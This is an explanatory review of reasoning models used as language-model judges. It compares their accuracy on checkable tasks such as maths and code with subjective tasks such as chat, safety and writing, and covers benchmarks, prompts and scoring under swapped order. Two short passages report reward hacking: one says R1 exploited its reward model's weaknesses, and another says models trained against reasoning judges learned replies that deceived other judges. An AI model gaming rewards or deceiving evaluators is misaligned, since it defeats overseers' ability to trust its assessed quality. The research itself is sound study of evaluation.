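# Off-the-shelf reasoning models as judges: checkable tasks and subjective tasks

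## Reasoning models, judges and the two kinds of task

A language-model judge is a language model that grades, compares or checks another model's output. It receives a question, one or more answers and instructions about what counts as good, and returns a verdict. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, sometimes thousands of words, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 are the best-known early examples.

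Many people now use reasoning models as judges off the shelf, with a prompt but no further training for judging. On mathematics and code, these models judge much better than comparable models that answer directly. On helpfulness, writing quality and safety, the advantage is smaller, and sometimes it disappears or reverses. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developers of leading open models teach them to reason on problems with verifiable answers and do not explicitly train them to judge. Skill at solving problems may therefore not carry over to judging, and whether it does has to be tested.

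### What judges are for

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues coined the name "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model) in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They wanted to rank chatbots on open-ended questions, but human votes were slow and expensive to collect. Most of the questions had no reference answer, so a simple program could not mark the replies, and older metrics that count overlapping words did not work either. They tried GPT-4 in place of the human voters. Its verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans matched each other.

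Besides ranking, a judge can pick the best of several candidate answers before a user sees any of them, or supply the reward when developers train another model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a typical case. To teach R1 to be helpful, the company prompted an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of replies, judging each pair four times with the replies in random order. It kept 66,000 pairs on which the averaged verdict was clear and used them to train a reward model, which learns from preference data to score responses, usually without writing out its reasons.

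The last use is oversight: checking the work of AI systems when people cannot check all of it themselves, or cannot check it well.

### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In a pairwise judgment, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. One chatbot repeats itself about the money supply, while the other discusses interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as judge, picks the second. Pairwise judgment works well when responses are close in quality, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

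A single score avoids that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a sample prompt that asks the judge to rate one response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its analysis first and the number last. Such a judge might respond to a travel blog post about Hawaii with a paragraph on the prose, then a 7. But one judge's 7 may not mean the same as another's, and two posts of slightly different quality may both get a 7. Some prompts combine the two formats. In *JudgeLRM* (2025), Chen, Hu and colleagues trained models specially for judging. Their prompt asks for a score out of ten for each of two answers, and the answer with the higher score wins.

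In the third format, the judge locates an error. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 3,400 worked solutions to mathematics problems, the judge gives the number of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is right. One problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Step 0 of the solution is that cosine repeats every 360°. Step 1 subtracts 360 and correctly gets cos 208°. Step 2 is that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, so the right verdict is 2. The judge looks only for the first error because later steps may follow validly from a false premise, and it is unclear whether to call such steps correct.

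With any of these formats one can also give the judge a reference answer to compare against, if one exists.

### What separates a reasoning model from a chat model

An ordinary chat model asked for a verdict may give one without explaining its reasoning. Prompting it to explain itself first helps. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of chatbot answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, for 20 trials. Under their default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 trials. A prompt that called for step-by-step reasoning cut this to 6, and a reference answer cut it to 3. The drop is large, though the sample is tiny. In one of the failures they describe, GPT-4 could solve the elementary problem when asked it separately, but was misled by the wrong answers it was judging.

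A chat model with the right prompt already does some reasoning, and the main thing it lacks is the habit of going back over its work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *From System 1 to System 2*, a survey of reasoning models, that the chains of thought of o1 and o3 contain phrases such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "Alternatively", where the model stops to check a step or tries another route. (The title refers to psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thought and slow, deliberate thought.) A prompt can ask for this behavior, but a reasoning model learns it in training.

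### Training on problems with known answers

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind of attempt that scored well. OpenAI reported that this training taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high school students, the chat model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact details. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users.

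DeepSeek-AI did publish a recipe, and it is surprisingly simple. For each question the model in training writes 16 attempts. A program then marks them. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer, which the model must put in a fixed place such as a box, with the known answer. For a programming problem it compiles the code and runs it against test cases. (There is also a reward for putting the working between the right tags.) The marks become a learning signal, the advantage, by comparison within the group:

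advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, leaving the tag reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

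The reward doesn't depend on how the model reasons. Yet DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained with this method alone, wrote longer and longer responses during training. It began to reconsider its own steps, suddenly used the word "wait" more often, and improved its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. This gives some reason to expect a reasoning model to judge well, since it has had a lot of practice finding mistakes, although the mistakes were its own.

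The recipe leaves out tasks that a program cannot mark. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Alibaba, the team removed questions that were not easily verifiable, including requests for general text generation, before teaching Qwen3 to reason. The reinforcement learning that followed used only 3,995 questions, each with a way to check the answer. DeepSeek-AI did use reward models for helpfulness and safety, but it added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second round of reinforcement learning. It limited them because with more steps the model began to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, a failure known as reward hacking.

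The effect shows in R1's intermediate versions. Reasoning-oriented reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two benchmarks that estimate which replies users would prefer, the results were mixed: AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 50.1 to 55.8, while ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The big gains on these two benchmarks came later, when DeepSeek added general data and preference rewards. OpenAI saw a similar pattern with human voters, who strongly preferred o1-preview, an early release of o1, to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some natural language tasks. These results are about writing answers, not judging them, but they show that the training helped more with checkable tasks than with subjective ones.

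### Thinking on and thinking off

The first reasoning models were separate from chat models, but Qwen3 combined the two in one model. The team fine-tuned the reasoning model on some examples with a chain of thought and others with that space left empty, so that a short flag in the prompt switches thinking on or off. The user can also limit the length of the chain of thought. When the model reaches the limit, the system stops the chain and tells the model to answer from its reasoning so far.

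By 2026 a switch for turning thinking on or off was common. Of the 21 open models for text, images and video in *S1Arena-MM* (2026), 13 have an official thinking mode. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models must cooperate to deal with a bomb, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 59.7% with no cap. The switch is very useful for studying judges because it lets a researcher change the thinking and keep the model. OpenAI has retired two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, from its programming interface and marked a third, o1, as deprecated.

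### From checkable to subjective

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires a reference label, the verdict that counts as correct. In a checkable (or verifiable) task, this label comes from a procedure, such as comparing a response with a known answer or running a test suite. In a subjective task, it comes from a human preference or from a standard that reasonable people could dispute.

Two benchmarks illustrate the contrast. In Chatbot Arena, a website that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues built, users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the reply they prefer, and that vote becomes the label. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) starts from exam and contest questions with known answers. It samples several responses from one model and pairs a response that passes the check with one that fails, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's preference.

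Most real tasks fall somewhere on a scale between these two. Programs are near the checkable end because tests, though they can miss bugs, give the same result whoever runs them. Factual answers are also near that end, but differences in wording can make them harder to check. Tan and colleagues found their automatic checkers rejecting correct answers over trivial formatting issues, and used a second model to filter out such cases.

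Proofs are harder to classify as checkable or subjective. If a proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so it is checkable in the way a program is. A proof or worked solution in ordinary prose needs a reader, because a wrong argument can still reach the right answer. Among the solutions in *ProcessBench* that reached the correct answer, Zheng and colleagues found an erroneous step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level problems. At least three annotators with doctoral-level expertise had to agree on each label, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. Still, whether a solution contains an error is a question of fact, which the annotators are trying to answer.

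It is less clear that a safety verdict has a correct answer. DeepSeek-AI collected 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" according to guidelines fixed in advance. Much of the labeling consists of applying those guidelines, so a label can be wrong. But another company could write different guidelines, and no procedure determines whose are right.

Labels for helpfulness are usually just preferences, and people disagree. If two humans agree on a little over 80% of comparisons, no judge can agree with both of them all the time. Poems are even harder to check. A poem may have no facts to get wrong, and a rule about rhyme or length tells us very little about whether it is good. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which it is hard to build a reliable reward.

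Judging a single reply can also involve both kinds of question. Tan and colleagues propose that a judge should check first whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether its style is pleasing. If the question is what the capital of Spain is, "Barcelona" therefore ranks above "1+1=2", because it is wrong but attempts an answer, while "1+1=2" is true but doesn't address the question. A helpful reply about tax law contains facts that a judge could look up, but the task is still subjective because the label also depends on tone, length and emphasis, in proportions that nobody has written down.

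### Where judges are most wanted

Judges are most needed where no automatic check, such as a program's test suite, is available. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning with automatic marking does not extend easily to domains where nobody can check the output directly, so a reward model or a judge has to supply the training signal. In the paper's experiments, models trained against reasoning judges learned to write replies that deceived other judges as well.

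The same difficulty is sharper in scalable oversight, the effective supervision of AI systems whose abilities approach or exceed those of their supervisors. Much of the work to be supervised is checkable in principle but has no answer key, such as a proof of a new theorem. People can struggle to check such work. The *ProcessBench* annotators only had to find errors in solutions to olympiad problems, but they hesitated until the researchers gave them reference solutions. Tan and colleagues warn that crowd workers judging hard questions may favor the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. A reasoning judge might be able to check problems that people cannot, and its record on problems with known answers is some evidence of whether it does. That record is much weaker evidence about its verdicts on safety or helpfulness, where the label depends on a contestable standard and the judge's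 original training offered less practice.

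## How to test whether reasoning makes a better judge

A basic test compares two judges that differ, as nearly as possible, only in whether they think before answering. Both judges get the same prompt and the same pairs of responses with reference labels hidden, and they see each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders. The evaluator scores their verdicts against the labels and reports the scores separately for each kind of task. For each kind, the measured gain from reasoning is the reasoning judge's score minus the other judge's score.

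Published studies make these choices differently, and a choice that looks like bookkeeping can change the measured gain by ten points.

### Choosing the items

The researcher should be able to defend the labels, which is easiest on checkable tasks. The source of the responses also matters. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both responses in each pair of the main *JudgeBench* set, so that a judge could not tell right from wrong by style. But this makes each wrong response one of GPT-4o's own mistakes, so the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o to judge.

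Another set of pairs, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, tests whether a judge does worse on its own responses. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's score fell by less than three points between the same two sets, so most of Claude's drop probably came from judging its own mistakes. A fair comparison therefore uses responses that neither judge wrote, or two judges with the same disadvantage.

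### Choosing the judges

If o1 beats GPT-4o on these pairs, the chain of thought may be the reason, but o1 is also the newer model. Better data or a stronger underlying model could make it a better judge even if it answered directly. Another possible confound is that GPT-4o generated the pairs itself. In *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) left closed models out of their comparison because it is unclear how the reasoning and non-reasoning versions are related.

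The best test compares the same model with thinking on and off, so that neither judge is newer or larger. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion.

A model may still reason with thinking turned off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares the two settings in five model families and notes that Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at its lowest setting, which Gemini 3.1 Pro does not offer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports a similar problem in Qwen3-8B. With thinking off, the model's visible answers to a set of mathematics problems contained 113 tokens that mark reflection, while those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, contained none. The models were solving problems rather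 than judging answers, but a judge could also keep reasoning with thinking off, and the test would then understate what reasoning adds. The test could also overstate it, if a model built for both settings is worse at answering directly than one trained only to do that.

The next best choice is a pair of siblings, two models trained from one base or within one series. Huang and colleagues used four such pairs, including DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B. Siblings have different weights, so a difference in their scores may come from the extra training rather than from reasoning about the item being judged. For example, Huang and colleagues found R1 weak at judging answers to knowledge questions, which they attribute to its training making it hallucinate more. A sibling comparison is good enough for someone who is choosing between two released models and doesn't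 care about the cause of the difference.

Comparing unrelated models is the least informative test, because it shows which model judges better but very little about why. With a closed reasoning model, one can still vary the effort setting. In Tan and colleagues' tests, o3-mini's score rose from 70.6% at low effort to 80.9% at high effort. This compares different amounts of reasoning, so it doesn't show how well the model would judge without any.

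### How much reasoning the prompt already asks for

A judge with thinking off can still reason in its visible reply. If the prompt tells it to compare the responses in writing before giving a verdict, it does a short version of what the thinking judge does, so the measured gain from thinking shrinks. Three kinds of prompt are common.

A bare-verdict prompt asks only for the choice. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used a similar prompt in which judges returned a verdict and a probability for each possible label, with no rationale. An explain-first prompt asks for reasons and then the verdict. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of prompt with thinking both on and off, but the templates they print differ slightly. The judge has to give "a short explanation" with thinking off and "an explanation" with thinking on, which favors the thinking judge.

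A more demanding prompt tells the judge to solve the problem itself, compare both responses with its solution, correct any mistakes it finds and only then decide. When Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o this prompt instead of one that asked only for a verdict, its score rose from 50.9% to 56.6% overall and from 66.1% to 75.0% on mathematics, but on code it got one fewer pair right out of 42. So a prompt alone can produce part of the gain that a careless comparison would credit to a reasoning model.

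But written reasons do not help every judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with SAGE, a benchmark of 650 questions with six answers each. SAGE has no reference labels and instead measures how often a judge contradicts itself when the same two answers swap places. In the easy set, the six answers come from six models of very different ability, and in the hard set, they all come from one model. The researchers ran 13 judges with a prompt that asked for an explanation before the verdict, then again with a prompt that forbade any rationale.

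Share of answer pairs on which the judge contradicted itself:

| Judge | Easy set, with reasons | Easy set, verdict only | Hard set, with reasons | Hard set, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 14.2% | 39.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
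| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |

Without written reasons, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set, but only seven did on the hard set. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need to write out their reasons and the strongest do not. The results fit that only roughly, since GPT-4o-mini improved even though it is not a strong model. R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they reply regardless of the prompt, so for them the change removed only the visible explanation.

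A prompt that makes a judge more consistent may not make it more accurate. Across the 13 judges, the less consistent ones made more errors on questions with labels, but that comparison is between different judges.

Using a bare-verdict prompt measures how much thinking helps compared with no written reasoning, while using an explain-first prompt measures how much a long, trained chain of thought helps compared with a short explanation that anyone can ask for. People choosing a judge usually want to know the second. It is better to run both, and a study that reports only one figure should include its prompt.

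### Running both orders

Judges often favor a response because of its position. When Feng and colleagues swapped the order of the responses in 1,120 pairs, Llama-3-8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them and Qwen3-4B on 44.4%. Newer models do better but still have this bias. *CodeHOI* (2026) uses judges to compare computer-generated scenes of hands and objects. Four judges at high reasoning effort, including Claude Opus 5.5, changed their preference on 11.7% to 20.0% of pairs when the order was swapped.

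Under the swapped-order rule, a pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both orders. An inconsistent verdict counts as wrong. Three judges that know nothing about the answers show how this differs from scoring a single order:

| Judge | Single order | Swapped-order rule |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% |
| Guesses once per pair and sticks to it | 50% | 50% |
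| Always picks the first response | 50% | 0% |

A judge that guesses afresh in each order is right both times on about 25% of pairs (½ × ½), while one that sticks to its first guess is right both times on about 50%. Real judges can behave like the second. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer response picks the same response in both orders, and it scores about 50% if length is unrelated to correctness. A judge that always picks the first response is right in only one order on every pair, so it scores 0%. If the right response comes first half the time, all three judges score about 50% when each pair is judged in a single order.

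The chance score under this rule therefore depends on how a judge guesses. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with the bare-verdict prompt as no better than random guessing, but that is true only if the guesser sticks to its guess. A judge that tossed a coin each time would score about half as much. PandaLM, an older model trained specially for judging, scored even lower, at 13.1%. Something besides guessing must have lowered its score, such as a strong preference for one position or a tendency to call ties.

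The two ways of scoring are closely related. Leaving ties aside, let C be the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, and F the share on which its verdict flips. A flipped pair is right in one order out of two, so:

accuracy averaged over both orders = C + F/2

score under the swapped-order rule = C

The difference is half the flip rate. A judge that flips on 20% of pairs loses 10 percentage points under the stricter rule, and one that flips on 5% loses 2.5.

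Thinking can also change the flip rate, so the choice of rule affects the measured gain. On the reasoning category of RewardBench, a set of labeled response pairs, Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 77.1% to 96.1%, a gain of 19 points. In a separate test on a sample of the benchmark, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. With these figures, the formula gives swapped-order scores of roughly 65% and 94%, a gain of about 29 points. In the chat category, consistency was 95.3% with and without thinking, so the gain is one point under either rule. The stricter rule therefore makes the contrast between the two categories look larger, even though the judge is the same. Averaged accuracy suits a judge that sees each pair once in a random order, while the swapped-order score suits one whose verdict counts only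 when it is the same in both orders.

Ties complicate the scoring. Tan and colleagues count a right verdict in one order and a tie in the other as correct, and two ties as wrong. A judge that picked at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would then score 33%, compared with 25% if it couldn't call ties. Feng and colleagues, who measure consistency, count a win followed by a tie as a contradiction. *mimeo* (2026), which also reports how consistent its judges are, points out that the chance level for consistency depends on how often a judge uses wins, losses and ties. A judge that called everything a tie would be perfectly consistent but would never identify the better answer.

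### Difficulty, saturation and reporting by category

A judge that already scores 97% can gain at most three points from reasoning, and less if some of the labels are wrong. Tan and colleagues report scores of up to 97% on the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench and suspect that some models saw the data in training. Such a benchmark is saturated, so a small gain on it is weak evidence of how much reasoning helps.

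Jayarao and colleagues' results for chat show the ceiling effect. On the same items and with the same thinking switch, thinking raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model from 64.0% to 83.0%, but the 4-billion-parameter model, already near the ceiling, only from 95.1% to 96.1%. Harder items can also reveal a gain. In Huang and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B beat its sibling by 1.7 points on RewardBench and by 19.4 on *JudgeBench*. Harder items don't always show a gain, however. DeepSeek-R1 was slightly ahead of V3 on RewardBench but behind it on *JudgeBench*.

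One way to partly correct for saturation is to compare the share of errors that thinking removed in each category. For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking removed about a fifth of the errors on chat and about five-sixths of those on reasoning. Saturation therefore explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Items can also be too hard to show whether reasoning helps. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, the smallest Qwen3 scored 44.5% with thinking off and 46.6% with it on, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The informative items are between too easy and too hard. Li and colleagues found that JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities, got 99.8% right on the items that 13 other language-model judges all got right. It trailed GPT-6 Astra only on items of middling difficulty.

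The same study shows why scores need to be broken down by category. Overall, JEV was only 1.7 points behind GPT-6 Astra, but it was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. The two are not a matched pair, so these gaps don't measure the effect of reasoning, but an average could hide that effect in the same way.

Breaking scores down by category leaves fewer items behind each score. The main set of *JudgeBench* has 350 pairs, of which only 42 are about code, so each code pair is worth 2.4 points. A matched pair of judges helps, because the items that both get right or both get wrong can be set aside. Suppose that, of the 42, the judge gets eight right only with thinking on and another four only with thinking off. The gain from thinking is four pairs, or nearly ten points. But if the two settings were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur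 about 39% of the time.

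## Gains by category when one judge faces many kinds of task

A gain on mathematics in one study is hard to compare with a gain on safety in another, because the judges, prompts and scoring rules usually differ. Several studies avoid this problem by testing the same pair of judges on a benchmark that covers many kinds of task. Most of them find the largest gains on mathematics and code. How far results in the other categories apply to subjective tasks depends on where the labels come from, and a category called "chat" may contain very little that is a matter of taste.

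### What the benchmarks contain

Researchers now also test judges on three well-known benchmarks built for reward models. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the oldest, contains 2,985 pairs of responses, chosen so that there is a fairly clear reason to prefer one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations. Outside its Ties category, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to write both responses in most pairs, so that a judge cannot succeed by recognizing the better model's style.

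| Benchmark | Category | Items | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 358 | A strong model's reply against a weak one's, or a high-rated reply against a low-rated one |
| | Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly, whether a reply follows the instruction or only seems to |
| | Safety | 740 | Whether a reply refuses a dangerous request, or answers a harmless one that sounds dangerous |
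| | Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code against buggy code (984); a reference solution against a model's wrong one (447) |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 475 | Agreement between two language models |
| | Precise instruction following | 160 | A program that checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| | Math | 183 | A majority vote among answers, then a manual check |
| | Safety | 450 | Written rubrics, then a manual check |
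| | Focus | 495 | Whether the reply answers the real prompt or a slightly altered one |
| | Ties | 102 | A manual check; several answers are right |
| RM-Bench | Chat | 129 | Human confirmation that one reply is accurate and the other contains a planted error |
| | Code | 228 | Unit tests |
| | Math | 529 | Known answers |
| | Safety | 441 | Whether the reply refuses or answers as it should |

Few of these labels record a preference between two good replies. A typical pair in RewardBench's Chat category compares a reply from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca, a much weaker model with 7 billion parameters. In RM-Bench, a chat item is a factual question. For one item, the right reply explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong reply only changes "superposition" to "entanglement". Liu and colleagues also wrote each response in three styles, from short to long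 and formatted. One reward model scored the right reply 4.48, the wrong one 4.47 and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

RewardBench has a fifth section with over 17,000 ordinary human preferences from older datasets. Lambert and colleagues gave it half the weight of the others because it is noisy, and they note that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on such data to 60–70%. The studies of reasoning judges leave this section out, so their chat results show how well a judge identifies which reply is clearly worse. That is easier to settle than which of two decent replies people would prefer.

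### Mathematics and code

The two studies that switched thinking on and off in Qwen3 models used different sets of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used RewardBench, RewardBench 2 without its Ties category, and JudgeBench. Jayarao and colleagues used RewardBench's four categories.

On all three benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found that thinking helped most on mathematics and code, and that accuracy also rose most per extra token there. They charted the changes by category without giving numbers. Jayarao and colleagues report that on the Reasoning category, which consists entirely of mathematics and code, thinking added 18.8 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 21.1 for the 1.7-billion one and 19.0 for the 4-billion one. On samples from a multilingual RewardBench with 23 language versions, the largest model gained 20.3 points on Reasoning.

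The same study reports how often the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts differed with thinking on and off. From those counts, the share of errors made with thinking off that disappeared with thinking on works out to 90% on Reasoning, 57% on Chat Hard, 56% on Chat and 39% on Safety. Thinking also made between 2% and 7% of the correct verdicts wrong, depending on the category. Some changes in each direction are probably chance, since these judges sample their answers and might change a verdict on a second run anyway. But the difference between 90% and 39% is too large to be chance, and a ceiling on the scores can't explain it either, because these are shares of errors.

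Thinking also takes more computation on these tasks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, Jayarao and colleagues measured 2.5 times as much computation on Reasoning and 1.5 times as much on Chat and Safety. Zhang and colleagues report higher ratios, about 19 times as many tokens for their smallest model and 6 times as many for the other two. Jayarao and colleagues' measure includes the work of reading the question and both responses, which is the same with or without thinking, while Zhang and colleagues count only the tokens a judge generates. The token ratio also varies with the material. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it was 11.2 on Magpie Ultra, a collection of general instructions, and 3.4 on WildGuardMix, which covers safety.

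### Chat, easy and hard

With Qwen3, the gain from thinking on ordinary Chat shrank to one point at the largest model size because of the ceiling effect. On Chat Hard, the gain grew with model size, from 2.1 points to 13.5 and then 18.7. Jayarao and colleagues write that Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gap between thinking and non-thinking, but their table shows a larger gap on Reasoning at every size.

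The 18.7-point gain on the chat category is weak evidence that reasoning helps with subjective tasks, because most of the category is closer to checkable. About 70% of its pairs come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test set designed to fool judges, where the wrong reply often reads well but answers a different request. A judge can catch this by comparing each reply with the instruction, without relying on taste.

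How a study groups these pairs also affects the gain it reports. Zhang and colleagues combine the two categories into one of 814 items. Combining them in the same way for the 4-billion-parameter model in the other study gives a gain of about 11 points, which doesn't reflect the gain on either the easy pairs or the hard ones.

Better evidence on open-ended replies comes from tests of judges that process images as well as text. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models a question about an image, two responses and a single criterion, such as clarity, and asked which response was better by that criterion alone. Nine doctoral students provided the reference labels, with three students labelling each item. Of these judgments, 1,000 are on open-ended tasks such as captioning, and 425 are on reasoning tasks from mathematics, science, coding and visual puzzles.

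GPT-4o, a chat model, scored 69.8% on the reasoning tasks and 69.6% on the open-ended ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 80.9% on the reasoning tasks, 11.1 points higher than GPT-4o, and 69.7% on the open-ended ones, 0.1 points higher.

Although the reasoning questions were checkable, their labels were human votes on the quality of an argument, not records of which answer was right. Xiong and colleagues kept only pairs in which both final answers were correct or both were wrong, then asked people about the logic, accuracy and concision of the working. Annotators also agreed somewhat more on the reasoning tasks (0.81 after correcting for chance, against 0.72 on the open-ended tasks), so the open-ended labels may be a little noisier.

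The scores by criterion are more informative than the averages. Change in accuracy on the open-ended tasks compared with GPT-4o, in percentage points:

| Criterion | o4-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +8.0 | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| Use of visual detail | +2.7 | +2.7 | −2.2 |
| No false claims | 0.0 | +7.2 | +9.9 |
| Creativity and expressiveness | −6.7 | −13.0 | −17.6 |
| Clarity | −3.4 | +2.8 | +2.8 |

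On the open-ended tasks, all three reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o on creativity and expressiveness, but two of them did much better at spotting false claims. The biggest gain on the reasoning tasks was also in spotting false claims, from 55.2% for GPT-4o to 84.2% for o3. Open-ended tasks evidently include some checkable questions, so an average gain near zero can hide gains on those questions and losses on matters of taste.

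These models differ from GPT-4o in more than their chain of thought, so the chain of thought may not be the cause. Xiong and colleagues also used GPT-4o, along with two other models, to select difficult items, which may have made the items harder for it. They ran a closer comparison with three models that other researchers had trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by reinforcement learning. The training had made these models better at solving problems but not at judging reasoning, and they became worse at recognizing when two criteria favored different responses.

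### Safety and knowledge

On RewardBench's Safety category, thinking raised scores by 0.3 points for the judge with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.1 for the one with 1.7 billion and 3.5 for the one with 4 billion. The two smaller judges scored only 47.8% and 71.6% with thinking off, so they gained little despite having room to improve. Zhang and colleagues likewise found small gains on safety and knowledge, and some losses.

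Jayarao and colleagues also gave the judges a written rubric that defined a proper refusal and penalized needless refusals of harmless requests. With thinking off, the rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on Safety by 11.2 points, three times as much as thinking did. On Reasoning, the rubric added 1.5 points, compared with 19.0 from thinking. This suggests that the judge did not know the standard behind the safety labels and could not work it out by thinking more. The rubric made the smallest model slightly worse, perhaps because that model could not apply a rubric.

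Malik and colleagues report a similar result for unmatched judges. Most of the 21 top models they list for RewardBench 2 are reward models that give a score without writing out reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model prompted to judge, scored highest of the 21 on Math (89.8%) and lowest on Safety (88.1%) and Focus (80.5%).

Knowledge questions are an awkward case for the division between checkable and subjective tasks, because they have right answers and yet reasoning helps little. Thinking gives a judge more chances to find a mistake in a derivation. It cannot give the judge a fact that it never learned. The one reversal among the pairs that Huang and colleagues tested seems to come from here. Their four pairs are siblings, and each cell gives the accuracy of the chat model and then of the reasoning model:

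| Pair | RewardBench | *JudgeBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, QwQ-32B | 89.3% → 91.1% | 60.4% → 79.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct and Thinking | 89.9% → 92.0% | 74.0% → 83.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Instruct and Thinking | 89.0% → 92.9% | 79.5% → 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 89.7% → 91.2% | 84.2% → 80.5% |

Huang and colleagues found that reasoning judges did better in most domains, with the clearest gains on code and mathematics. R1 was weak on knowledge tasks, which make up about half of *JudgeBench*, and this lowered its total score considerably. They blame that weakness on R1's "zero" training, reinforcement learning with no worked examples first, which another paper had linked to hallucination.

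That explanation is weak. The paper did not check whether R1's wrong verdicts contained invented facts. The "zero" recipe also belongs to R1-Zero, while R1 had further training, some of it on general data. Another possibility is that V3 was unusually strong on *JudgeBench*, where it outscored every other judge in the table, including all four reasoning models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and an update with better reasoning in March 2025, and the paper doesn't specify which version it used. If it was the update, R1 was compared with a newer model that had already learned some of the same skills.

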